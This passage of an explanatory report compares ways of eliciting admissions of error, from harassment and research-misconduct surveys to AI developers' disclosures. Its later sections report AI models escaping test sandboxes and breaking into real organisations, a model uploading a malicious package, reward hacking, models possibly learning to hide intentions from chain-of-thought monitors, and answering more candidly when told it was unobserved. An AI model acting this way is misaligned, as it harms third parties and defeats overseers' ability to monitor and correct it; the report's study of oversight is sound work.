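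The effect of the garbling is harder to separate from the effect of the reassurance that came with it. Interviewers told the garbled group that the system made it "safe to report an issue" and that the researchers fully protected their answers. The direct group had heard a promise of confidentiality when they agreed to take part, but no reassurance just before the sensitive questions. If workers were responding to the reassurance, a company could get the same result without altering any answers. Boudreau and colleagues admit that they cannot settle this and propose comparing the usual garbling with a version that switches only one answer in a hundred.

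### Later trials

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues have since planned that comparison in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025), a trial with 5,377 workers at three to five factories that supply an international clothing company. The trial assigns a third of the workers to direct questions, a third to garbling at 1% and a third to garbling at 20%. The scripts for the two garbled groups differ only in the percentage, so any difference between the groups' answers should come from the amount of protection and not from the reassurance.

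If workers judge their risk according to the formula, the 20% version should produce many more reports than the lower-rate version, because a "yes" is genuine 23% of the time in the first and 86% of the time in the second. If the two versions produce similar numbers of reports, the result will be harder to interpret. Workers may be satisfied with any degree of deniability, may expect that a supervisor who sees a leaked file won't know the rate, or may struggle with percentages. They may also prefer the lower rate because it puts fewer false complaints on record and gives the company better information. The researchers therefore plan to ask workers about their reasons.

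The trial also checks for false answers. Interviewers ask whether an accident at the factory has killed any workers, and the researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports. If more workers say "yes" under garbling at a factory with no fatal accident, some of them are probably confused or lying. The first experiment had no such outside check, though this one won't prove that individual reports of harassment are true.

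The registry entry *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), last updated on 4 January 2026, gives an end date of 31 March 2026 and lists no results. The plan says the team has repeated its main finding in a community survey and a pilot, but does not give the size of the effects. The original experiment does not appear to have been published in a journal yet. Boudreau's CV (2025) lists it as a working paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* has asked the team to revise and resubmit.

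### From complaints to admissions

The 290% increase is relative to direct questioning, so it doesn't measure what an organisation gains by asking staff instead of waiting for them to report. The only evidence on that from Bangladesh is a non-randomised comparison with the factory's own channels. An organisation that now relies on volunteered reports might gain from asking and gain again from garbling, but it can't apply the 290% to the reports it already receives.

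Admitting a mistake also differs from reporting harassment. In the researchers' model, a harassed worker gets some satisfaction from acting against the person who hurt her. An engineer who admits skipping a test gets no such satisfaction, and part of what deters her may be her own embarrassment, which garbling doesn't reduce. But she has little reason to confess to something she didn't do, so malicious false reports should be less of a problem.

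Garbling might therefore help with mistakes that people hide because they fear how others will use the record. It would help much less with mistakes they consider trivial or have forgotten, and it gives the organisation only a rate. A manager could learn that about 6% of engineers had skipped a required test, but not which releases were affected. To repair the damage, she would still need someone to describe what happened under a different protection, such as confidentiality or immunity.

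## Scientists asked about their own misconduct

The Bangladeshi workers were reporting what supervisors had done to them, whereas scientists who answer surveys about research misconduct have to report themselves, and for something much worse than an oversight. Fabrication means inventing data, and falsification means wilfully distorting data or results. Admitting either could end a career if the answer became known, so these surveys show how much a direct question can reveal when people have a strong reason to hide the truth.

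### What scientists admit and what they say about colleagues

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined the results of 18 surveys, most of them American. In the seven that asked about the respondent's own conduct, an estimated 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). In the twelve that asked about colleagues, 14.12% knew of someone who had (9.91% to 19.72%).

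Several scientists can report the same colleague, so the two figures don't show that six out of seven guilty scientists lie about their misconduct. If one scientist in a department of 50 has falsified data, seven colleagues know, and everyone answers honestly, then 2% admit falsification and 14% report it in a colleague. One survey reduced this multiple counting by asking only one researcher per department about the past three years. In that survey, 5.2% had observed fabrication or falsification, the lowest figure among the surveys about colleagues, though one person is unlikely to know about every case in a department.

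Scientists may also judge colleagues more harshly than themselves. In one survey that Fanelli cites, 24% of the cases respondents described did not meet the US government's definition of misconduct.

The 2% may still be inaccurate. Among research trainees at the University of California, San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would leave out, cherry-pick or invent data if it got them a grant or a publication. Some who are willing to do this may never have done it, and omitting data is milder than inventing it, but the gap is hard to explain if everyone was candid about the past. Admissions also declined over the years while reports about colleagues did not. Fanelli thinks scientists have become less willing to admit misconduct, not less likely to commit it.

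The survey of one researcher per department also asked what had happened to each case. Respondents described 115 cases, including some of plagiarism. They had reported 24.4% themselves, and someone else had reported another 33.3%. As far as they knew, nobody had reported the other 42% or so. A similar follow-up question would have made the pilot survey more informative.

Wording also affected how many scientists admitted misconduct. When Fanelli included only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the share fell from 1.97% to 1.06%. Scientists were also more willing to say they had modified results to improve the outcome than to say they had reported results they knew to be untrue. Many apparently didn't regard the improved data as false. Respondents asked about a named offence have to decide whether they committed it, just as a nurse asked about "errors" has to decide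 what counts as one. These comparisons are mostly between different surveys, but the effect of the two words remained after Fanelli controlled for how researchers delivered the questionnaire and whether it asked about colleagues.

Postal surveys had higher response rates than questionnaires that researchers handed out, but produced fewer reports of misconduct, so a high response rate is weak evidence that people answered candidly. Fanelli suggests that people may trust a form more if they can return it by hand rather than by post.

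### Rewarding truthful answers

Three American researchers emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and received 2,155 responses. The survey covered ten practices, most of them questionable research practices, which can mislead readers without necessarily amounting to fraud. For one group, the researchers used a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum to reward truthful answers.

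Under the rule, each person says whether they have done something and guesses how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. If the psychologists typically predict that 30% will say "yes" and 40% do, "yes" earns points. "No" loses points, because they predicted 70% and only 60% gave that answer. Accurate guesses also earn points.

This scoring favours the truth because people treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. A psychologist who has dropped an inconvenient measure will tend to think the practice is more common than her colleagues think it is. She therefore believes they are likely to underestimate the number of "yes" answers, so she expects "yes" to score better than "no", provided that the others answer honestly.

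The psychologists never saw the formula, but the researchers told them that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity of their choice, and gave them a link to a paper about the method. The comparison group knew only that the researchers would make a donation. The experiment therefore tested the effect of asking people to be truthful when they believe that lying will cost a charity money, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the request from that of the money.

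| Practice | Ordinary survey | With truth-telling reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left some of a study's measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Decided whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

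Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping are statistically reliable after correction for the ten comparisons. Admissions of falsification nearly tripled, but they were so rare that chance could explain the increase. The reward tended to increase admissions more for practices that the psychologists found harder to defend, which makes sense, since people have little reason to lie about something they consider acceptable. This pattern was weaker when the researchers left out falsification.

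They also combined the admissions with the psychologists' guesses about one another and estimated that 9% had falsified data, over five times the 1.7% who admitted it. The 9% estimate depends heavily on those guesses, which could be wrong in the same ways as reports about colleagues.

A smaller experiment by the same team produced a larger effect with a much simpler change, to the answer options. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8. Those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0, and most of their admissions were "once or twice". Evidently, some people who have done something once or twice answer "no" when the only alternative is "yes". This may also help explain why the "How many times" question that Minson and colleagues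 put to students drew more admissions, in addition to the fact that it presumed the behaviour.

Estimates for the same practice can still vary widely between surveys. When researchers repeated the main survey with Italian psychologists, 47.9% admitted leaving out a measure. A German version put the prevalence below 10%, but it used different wording and defined prevalence differently.

### Randomised response

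A scientist who distrusts a promise of anonymity may deny misconduct whatever the reward. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to disguise each person's answer.

Suppose each scientist privately spins a spinner that lands on "I have falsified data" 80% of the time and "I have never falsified data" 20% of the time, then says only whether the statement is true of them. If 50 out of 1,000 scientists have falsified data, about 40 of them will land on the first statement and say "true". Of the 950 who haven't, about 190 will land on the second statement and also say "true". The researcher will hear "true" from about 230 people, or 23%.

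If p is the share who have falsified data, the share who say "true" is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which equals 0.2 + 0.6p. Since 23% said "true", p is (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.05. But only 40 of the 230 people who said "true" have falsified data, so the researcher learns little about any one of them from the answer.

*Research Misconduct*, which describes a survey of Iranian medical graduates, states that the method assumes that researchers know the odds of the device and that respondents follow the instructions and answer truthfully. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, but the second can fail.

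The largest use of randomised response with scientists is the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, reported by Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. The survey used the method for only two questions, on fabrication and falsification, because it takes respondents longer to answer. An estimated 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years (95% interval 2.9% to 5.7%), 4.2% had falsified research (2.8% to 5.6%), and 8.3% had done at least one of the two. Earlier surveys had typically found 2% to 3%, and Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be more valid because the method gave respondents added protection.

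A market research company kept the respondents' email addresses, and the research team never handled them. The company sent 63,778 emails, but even with this safeguard only 6,813 researchers completed the survey. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a reliable response rate only for the eight institutions that had supplied addresses, where it was about 21%. Randomised response protects people who answer, but it can't detect fraud by researchers who ignore the invitation.

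The protection also made the estimates much less precise. If 4.3% of 6,813 people had answered "yes" to a direct question, the margin of error would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The survey's margin was 1.4 points, roughly what a direct question would give with 800 people. The results for individual fields are even noisier. In the arts and humanities, the estimate for having fabricated or falsified (8.4%) is higher than the sum of the estimates for fabricating (0.7%) and falsifying (6.1%), which is impossible for the true rates.

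Researchers can also protect respondents by collecting forms anonymously. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a 2025 report on a survey in Ethiopia, used questionnaires that were returned in a way that kept even the researchers from linking a form to a person. This method adds no noise to the answers, but respondents have to believe that they are anonymous. The report's definition of misconduct also includes plagiarism and evading research ethics rules, so its overall rates would not be comparable with the Dutch ones.

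### When an innocent answer looks like a confession

Randomised response requires some innocent people to give an answer that sounds guilty. In one version, respondents toss a coin to find out whether to answer the question or simply mark "yes". A scientist who has never falsified data may have to mark "yes" when asked whether he has. His answer makes those of guilty colleagues less conspicuous, but it doesn't benefit him, and somebody might take it for a confession. He can avoid that risk by ignoring the coin and marking "no".

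A few such refusals can ruin the estimate. In the spinner example, 190 innocent scientists should say "true". If 30 of them say "false" to be safe, the researcher hears "true" from 200 people and concludes that nobody has falsified data. If 40 do, the estimate falls to −1.7%, even though all 50 guilty scientists followed the instructions.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments on randomised response in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. The technique often produced lower estimates than direct questions, and in several experiments less accurate ones. Some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers presented it that way, as one would expect if people feared looking guilty. A simple change designed to ease this fear reduced the problem.

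Other researchers have found that people can't or won't follow the procedure. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) concluded this in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, based on a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults. In an online experiment with 6,505 people, researchers compared answers about cheating in dice games with actual cheating. Two common versions of randomised response did not reduce misreporting. Fanelli describes a survey of economists that found no more admissions with the coin than without it, though only 94 people took part.

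Letting people decline to answer doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal can look like guilt too. In *Do indirect questions reduce lying about corruption?*, Clarke, Friesenbichler and Wong (2015) studied managers in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka and classed some as reticent, or inclined to hold back on sensitive subjects. The reticent managers were less likely than others to report corruption, but also less likely to refuse to answer. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these managers may have seen a refusal as a tacit admission. An organisation that gets an answer from everyone may therefore have received many false denials.

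Reticence also greatly affected estimates from indirect questions, which in corruption surveys typically ask about firms like the respondent's own. An indirect question may draw more admissions than a direct one, as it did among John's newspaper readers, but it evidently doesn't make reticent people candid.

Hard garbling, which Boudreau and colleagues used with the garment workers, avoids asking innocent people to incriminate themselves, because the computer enters the false "yes" for them. They may still dislike having a "yes" on file, but they can't bias the estimate by refusing to give that answer.

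### False admissions

Protected questions can also err in the other direction. The crosswise model is a relative of randomised response that needs no coin or spinner. A respondent is given a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. The birthday provides the randomness that a spinner otherwise would, and neither answer sounds like a confession. *When to Protect* notes that the method is mathematically identical to one version of randomised response.

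The crosswise model usually produces higher estimates than direct questions. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared the two across 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88 percentage points. Researchers have often taken such increases as proof of greater honesty, assuming that nobody falsely admits to something shameful.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption with 1,685 members of a German online panel. They included two questions to which almost everyone's true answer was no: whether respondents had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, which is extremely rare in Germany. When they asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model gave estimates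 of 8% and 5%.

Careless answering could produce errors of this size. If nobody has had a transplant, but a share r of respondents choose "same" or "different" at random, the crosswise formula gives an estimate of r/2. The 8% could therefore come from only 16% of people answering at random. Höglinger and Diekmann looked for explanations, including people rushing through the instructions and harmless questions not having the expected odds, but no single cause accounted for all the errors.

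Their survey also found a rate of excessive drinking 12 percentage points higher with the crosswise model than with direct questions. Without the transplant and Chagas questions, this would have looked like a success, but some of the additional reports of excessive drinking may be false. The average gain across the literature, 4.88 points, is no larger than the errors for the two rare conditions.

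In one study, the crosswise model recovered the known prevalence of a sensitive attribute, while a direct question badly underestimated it. Defenders of the model can cite this result, but an overall estimate can be accurate because individual errors cancel out. Höglinger and Diekmann checked their respondents' answers about school qualifications against what the same people had said earlier. The crosswise model wrongly classified 7% of those without the attribute as having it, but the overall estimate was close to the truth because of errors in the opposite direction.

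These results make the Dutch estimates harder to interpret. The Dutch survey used a different procedure, which may have worked better. But if even half as many people made false admissions as the 8% who did so for transplants, those would account for nearly all of the 4.3% who had supposedly fabricated data. Refusals by innocent respondents would have pushed the estimate down. The protection probably encouraged some honest admissions, but the total doesn't show how many.

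Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* extends the concern about false admissions to the item count technique, which also hides individual answers. An easy way to detect false admissions is to include a question whose true answer is known to be no, like the one about transplants. If a protected survey finds that 5% of staff have done something impossible, its other estimates are suspect too.

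### Misconduct and honest error

Fanelli treats the intention to deceive as essential to misconduct, so an honest mistake in analysing data does not count. Outsiders often find it hard to tell the two apart, because a scientist who has falsified data can claim to have made a mistake. An honest scientist may also worry that colleagues will take an admitted mistake for fraud.

The findings about wording probably apply to honest errors, because people also disagree about what counts as an error. The "once or twice" option should help too, since someone who has forgotten a check once may not think of herself as a person who skips checks.

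The Dutch survey's direct questions about questionable research practices come closest to measuring ordinary carelessness. Respondents rated how often they engaged in each practice from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and a rating of 5 or more counted as frequent. 14.5% frequently kept inadequate notes of their research, and 14.7% frequently paid insufficient attention to equipment, skills or expertise. Thousands of researchers were willing to admit poor work in an anonymous survey without randomised response. But they were describing habits, which is easier than admitting a particular mistake that somebody would then have to correct.

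The gain from rewarding truthful answers probably extends less well to honest mistakes. It tended to be largest for practices that psychologists found hard to defend, and honest mistakes are usually easier to excuse. Randomised response might help where people fear punishment even for honest mistakes, but its statistical problems would remain.

Scientists cannot report an error they never noticed, even if a survey offers a reward or uses a spinner. Someone who invented data knows it, but someone who mislabelled a spreadsheet column may not.

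## AI developers: training errors that came out through questions and searches

AI developers also make errors that the people responsible don't notice at the time. Several of these errors concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Staff and automatic monitors can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found that a monitor that could read it was very good at catching a model that tried to get round the tests on its programming tasks.

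Developers therefore try not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the chain of thought and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat, the model may learn to stop cheating, or to cheat without writing about it. In the second case, monitors that read the chain of thought can't detect the cheating. Similarly, staff may stop admitting errors if their manager punishes them for whatever they admit.

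OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both accidentally let graders see the chain of thought. Questions from outsiders helped expose one of these errors, and an automatic search exposed another.

### METR's checklist for Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has an appendix on how the reviewers got their information.

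METR received a draft of the report on 20 August. It then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of specific statements that an outside evaluator asks an AI developer to confirm or correct. The checklist had ten main statements, and METR asked for a brief explanation of each answer. One statement was that nobody knew of any reason why the model's chain of thought might look misleadingly innocent. More specific statements were listed under it, including that the model had not received negative rewards for writing about deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour.

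Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including the extent of this pressure. Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic attributed the confusion to internal miscommunication. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the company had unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. It is not public whether anyone at Anthropic knew that the first answer was wrong. Whoever built the graders presumably knew what the graders could see, but may not have known that it mattered or that the company was telling an outside reviewer otherwise.

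Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the Anthropic report as six months of work that required information from hundreds of people. In a company that size, someone can give a sincere but wrong answer while a colleague knows the right one. When a question is put to a company rather than to a single employee, the answer also depends on whom the respondent thinks to consult.

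The wording may also have mattered. A checklist of reassuring statements is similar to the questions Minson and colleagues tested that presumed there was no problem, because the easiest reply is to agree. Asking how much pressure there was comes closer to presuming that there was some, and questions that presumed a problem drew more disclosures in their iPod experiment. However, METR had also read the first answer and wanted details when it asked its second question, which could have drawn more disclosure whatever the wording.

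A company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully confirm some of the checklist's statements, because it knows of no problem. METR partly avoided this in a statement about whether the model had ever deliberately performed badly in tests. To confirm it, a company had to say both that nobody had observed such behaviour and that it had run monitoring that should have detected it.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage. The lack of reports is weak evidence that staff had no doubts, because an engineer who knew what the graders could see might not have considered it a breach of policy, much as a nurse may not consider an expected side effect an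 incident.

METR tried to check the checklist answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's. A single interview is a weak check because, if one in ten of the relevant staff knew about a wrong answer, a randomly chosen interviewee would have only a 10% chance of knowing. With five interviewees, the chance that at least one knew would be 41%.

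METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. Employees who know that an answer is wrong can then object, but finding interviewees who haven't read the answers becomes harder. The answers remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which of the other statements Anthropic confirmed.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the exercise supported changes to the company's practices, including training changes meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, so the correction affected the quality of the evidence more than the conclusion.

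### OpenAI's detector

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training exposes the chain of thought to graders, scanned past training runs with it, and found that graders had seen the chain of thought of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the discovery and assesses a draft of OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used an affected grader on 1.5% of the attempts in training.

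Redwood Research's earlier article about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this error, and Redwood had heard that some people at OpenAI were working hard to prevent it. If someone had asked those people whether any grader could see the reasoning, they would probably have said no and believed it.

Questions became more useful once OpenAI knew about the error. Redwood's reviewer at first struggled to evaluate key claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI's staff then added answers to all the most important questions. They did not publish how much reinforcement learning the models had undergone, because that is commercially sensitive. Without this figure, outsiders can't easily judge whether a weak effect on the grader could have added up to a large effect on the model.

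OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and by OpenAI's own measure the models' reasoning remained about as easy to monitor as before. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern about the error. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave worrying goals out of their reasoning. Redwood thought that a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people would have no reason to be convinced.

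### Anthropic's later errors

METR's questions to Anthropic in 2025 did not end the problem. In a 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, doing office work, and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In describing the error, Anthropic does not explain who found it or how.

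A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed this error when it released the model, but again apparently didn't say publicly how it was discovered. Commenters on Redwood's article point to further cases, with 7.8% of episodes affected for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8. Webull reports that Anthropic later estimated the share at 2.7% for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and described this as a lower bound. New controls are supposed to bring the share below 0.1%.

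In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mentions that the company answered more than two dozen of its questions. The larger error had also affected this model, but Anthropic disclosed it only later, with Mythos Preview. If nobody at the company knew about the error yet, even a question specifically about the chain of thought would have revealed it only by prompting someone to check.

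It is unclear how much harm the 8% did. One reader argues that a grader checking whether a model has completed an office task does not need the model's reasoning, so seeing it would change nothing. Others reply that a grader may well mark down an attempt if the model says it intends to cheat. Anthropic says the graders sometimes included preference models, which judge how good an attempt is and could plausibly react to such a statement. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

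Redwood's researchers think a simple audit would probably have caught the larger error. An auditor would check 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received to see whether any included the chain of thought. If a share s of episodes is affected, the chance of finding at least one affected episode in n random examples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to four of the errors.

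| Models | Share affected | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6 (smaller error) | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

An audit of a few hundred examples would therefore probably have revealed all of these errors except the smallest. Redwood's researchers guess that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. They admit they are speculating about how Anthropic works.

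Redwood's researchers also make their estimate conditional on the auditor recognising an exposed chain of thought as a fault. After the miscommunication over Opus 4, nobody could take this for granted. They suggest an automatic test that depends less on the auditor's judgement, in which a program changes only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

### Agents that reached the open internet

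Anthropic's largest searches concerned what its models had done during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

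Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They started on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left a connection open. The models broke into the systems of real organisations, one of which lost login details and had a database of several hundred rows exposed.

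Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, knew about the open connection. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins either. Before the search, an honest employee at any of these organisations would have said nothing had happened.

A fourth incident came out in August. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that the AI agent it had used to find the relevant records quickly missed some of them. Staff found these while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the first three incidents. The missed records included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. An outsider's request for records therefore uncovered an incident that nobody had known to ask about.

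Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, therefore credits this search with discoveries that Anthropic had already made.

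The large search is still useful evidence that Anthropic has few serious incidents of this kind left to find, but it may have missed some. Finding all four known incidents is a fairly weak test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and the investigators already knew what these four looked like.

Anthropic measured the reliability of a different monitor more directly, by testing part of its training-monitoring system on a set of known, realistic reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview, the system detected about 90% of these hacks often enough to rate them as a severe issue.

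Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also give it too much weight. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while repeatedly writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran a monitor for sabotage and recklessness on the transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half.

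Anthropic's own investigators had also relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In July, they reported that the models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were simulated. After more tests, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

The investigators also asked Mythos 5 about the incident. Its answers were inconsistent, but it was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. People who promise confidentiality hope for a similar effect, though it would be rash to draw conclusions about staff from a language model's replies.

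### Errors that somebody has to know about first

Asking staff about errors reveals only those that somebody has noticed, unless the question prompts a search. Suppose a developer has made ten errors and its staff have noticed four. If everyone answers honestly, asking reveals all four. If staff disclose as often as the negotiators in Schweitzer and Croson's experiment, it reveals two or three. Finding the six unnoticed errors requires a search, however well the manager words her questions.

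None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an employee who knew about an error and kept quiet until someone asked. The Opus 4 miscommunication comes closest, since at least one person could probably have corrected the first answer. The four break-ins were clearly errors that nobody knew about. OpenAI's grading errors probably were too, though its detector could show only what the graders had seen, not whether any employee had noticed.

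The public record would contain few cases of AI developers' employees keeping quiet about errors even if such cases were common. A search of logs can find an error, but it is much less likely to show that someone noticed the error and said nothing. In the opening section's example, a search might reveal that the data filter was off for two days, but not that the engineer had seen the setting and closed the file. A developer that did find this out would also have little reason to publish it.

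Questions and log searches can't replace each other, because an engineer may have doubts about something that no log records, and a log may record something that no engineer noticed. METR's request for details about Opus 4 had some of the benefits of both, because it gave Anthropic a reason to investigate something that its staff thought they already knew.

A company may also have a reason not to look for incidents. As The Next Web points out, a company has a duty to report an incident only once it knows about it. Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts costs money and, at least in the short term, can only add to what the company has to report.

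### METR's questions to four developers

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR also used a questionnaire and other requests to ask for non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

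METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what METR could disclose of their non-public information, and METR published a joint report in May. The joint report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The terms made it easier for a company both to take part and to hide a bad answer. Until it approved the release of its information, a company could leave without METR telling the public. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't know whether another company began and left. In the opening section's model, the option to leave silently lowers r, the harm a company expects from answering. But a company can use that option after seeing how damaging its answers are.

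Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that the need for good relationships with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

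The four companies had no right to approve the joint report. In that respect, METR was freer than in 2025, when a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review for confidential information before publication. The companies received a draft of the joint report a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Companies shared few new incidents in the pilot. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of these in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Participating companies shared the other two anonymously. METR probably knew which companies these were, because it allowed companies to anonymise their information. If so, the two reports were confidential, and anonymous only to readers.

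Only two incidents came from the four companies, but the companies had already published many others. All 24 public cases came from Anthropic and OpenAI, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its models. Anthropic's count may be high because the company looked harder and was more open, as with Edmondson's hospital units, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more than Google's or Meta's. METR also included public incidents only when the company had described them in enough detail, which raises the count for companies that write long reports.

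Selection also affects how severe the listed incidents are. None of the agents on the list took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

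A company answers questions through particular people, usually ones it has chosen, even when it wants to be candid. The Bangladeshi garment workers each received a phone call and could answer without consulting their managers. An engineer at an AI developer, however, may never see the questions METR sends to her employer, so she may never have to choose between answering truthfully and lying. She can still report concerns through her company's standing channels, but she would have to volunteer the information.

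METR's investigation of the four break-ins may come closer to questioning staff directly. Anthropic says METR will have access to its employees for an initial eight weeks, and that they can share confidential information. If METR can choose whom to interview, it could ask the people who set up the tests whether anything seemed wrong before July. Their answers might reveal a warning that isn't in any of the transcripts.

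## Reporting channels and legal duties inside AI developers

Outside evaluators such as METR question a developer only occasionally. At other times, an engineer who notices something wrong has to use her employer's own reporting channels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares these channels at nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses evidence available by 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of the companies answered, although one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

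### The channels that staff have now

The table covers the five developers with the most information available. Some details for Google and all the details for xAI come from an earlier Future of Life Institute survey from winter 2025.

| Developer | Public policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default | Yes, and investigators can reply |
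| OpenAI | Yes | Human resources, lawyers, compliance staff, the board or an outside party | Yes |
| Google | Only a code of conduct | Several recipients named in the code | Yes |
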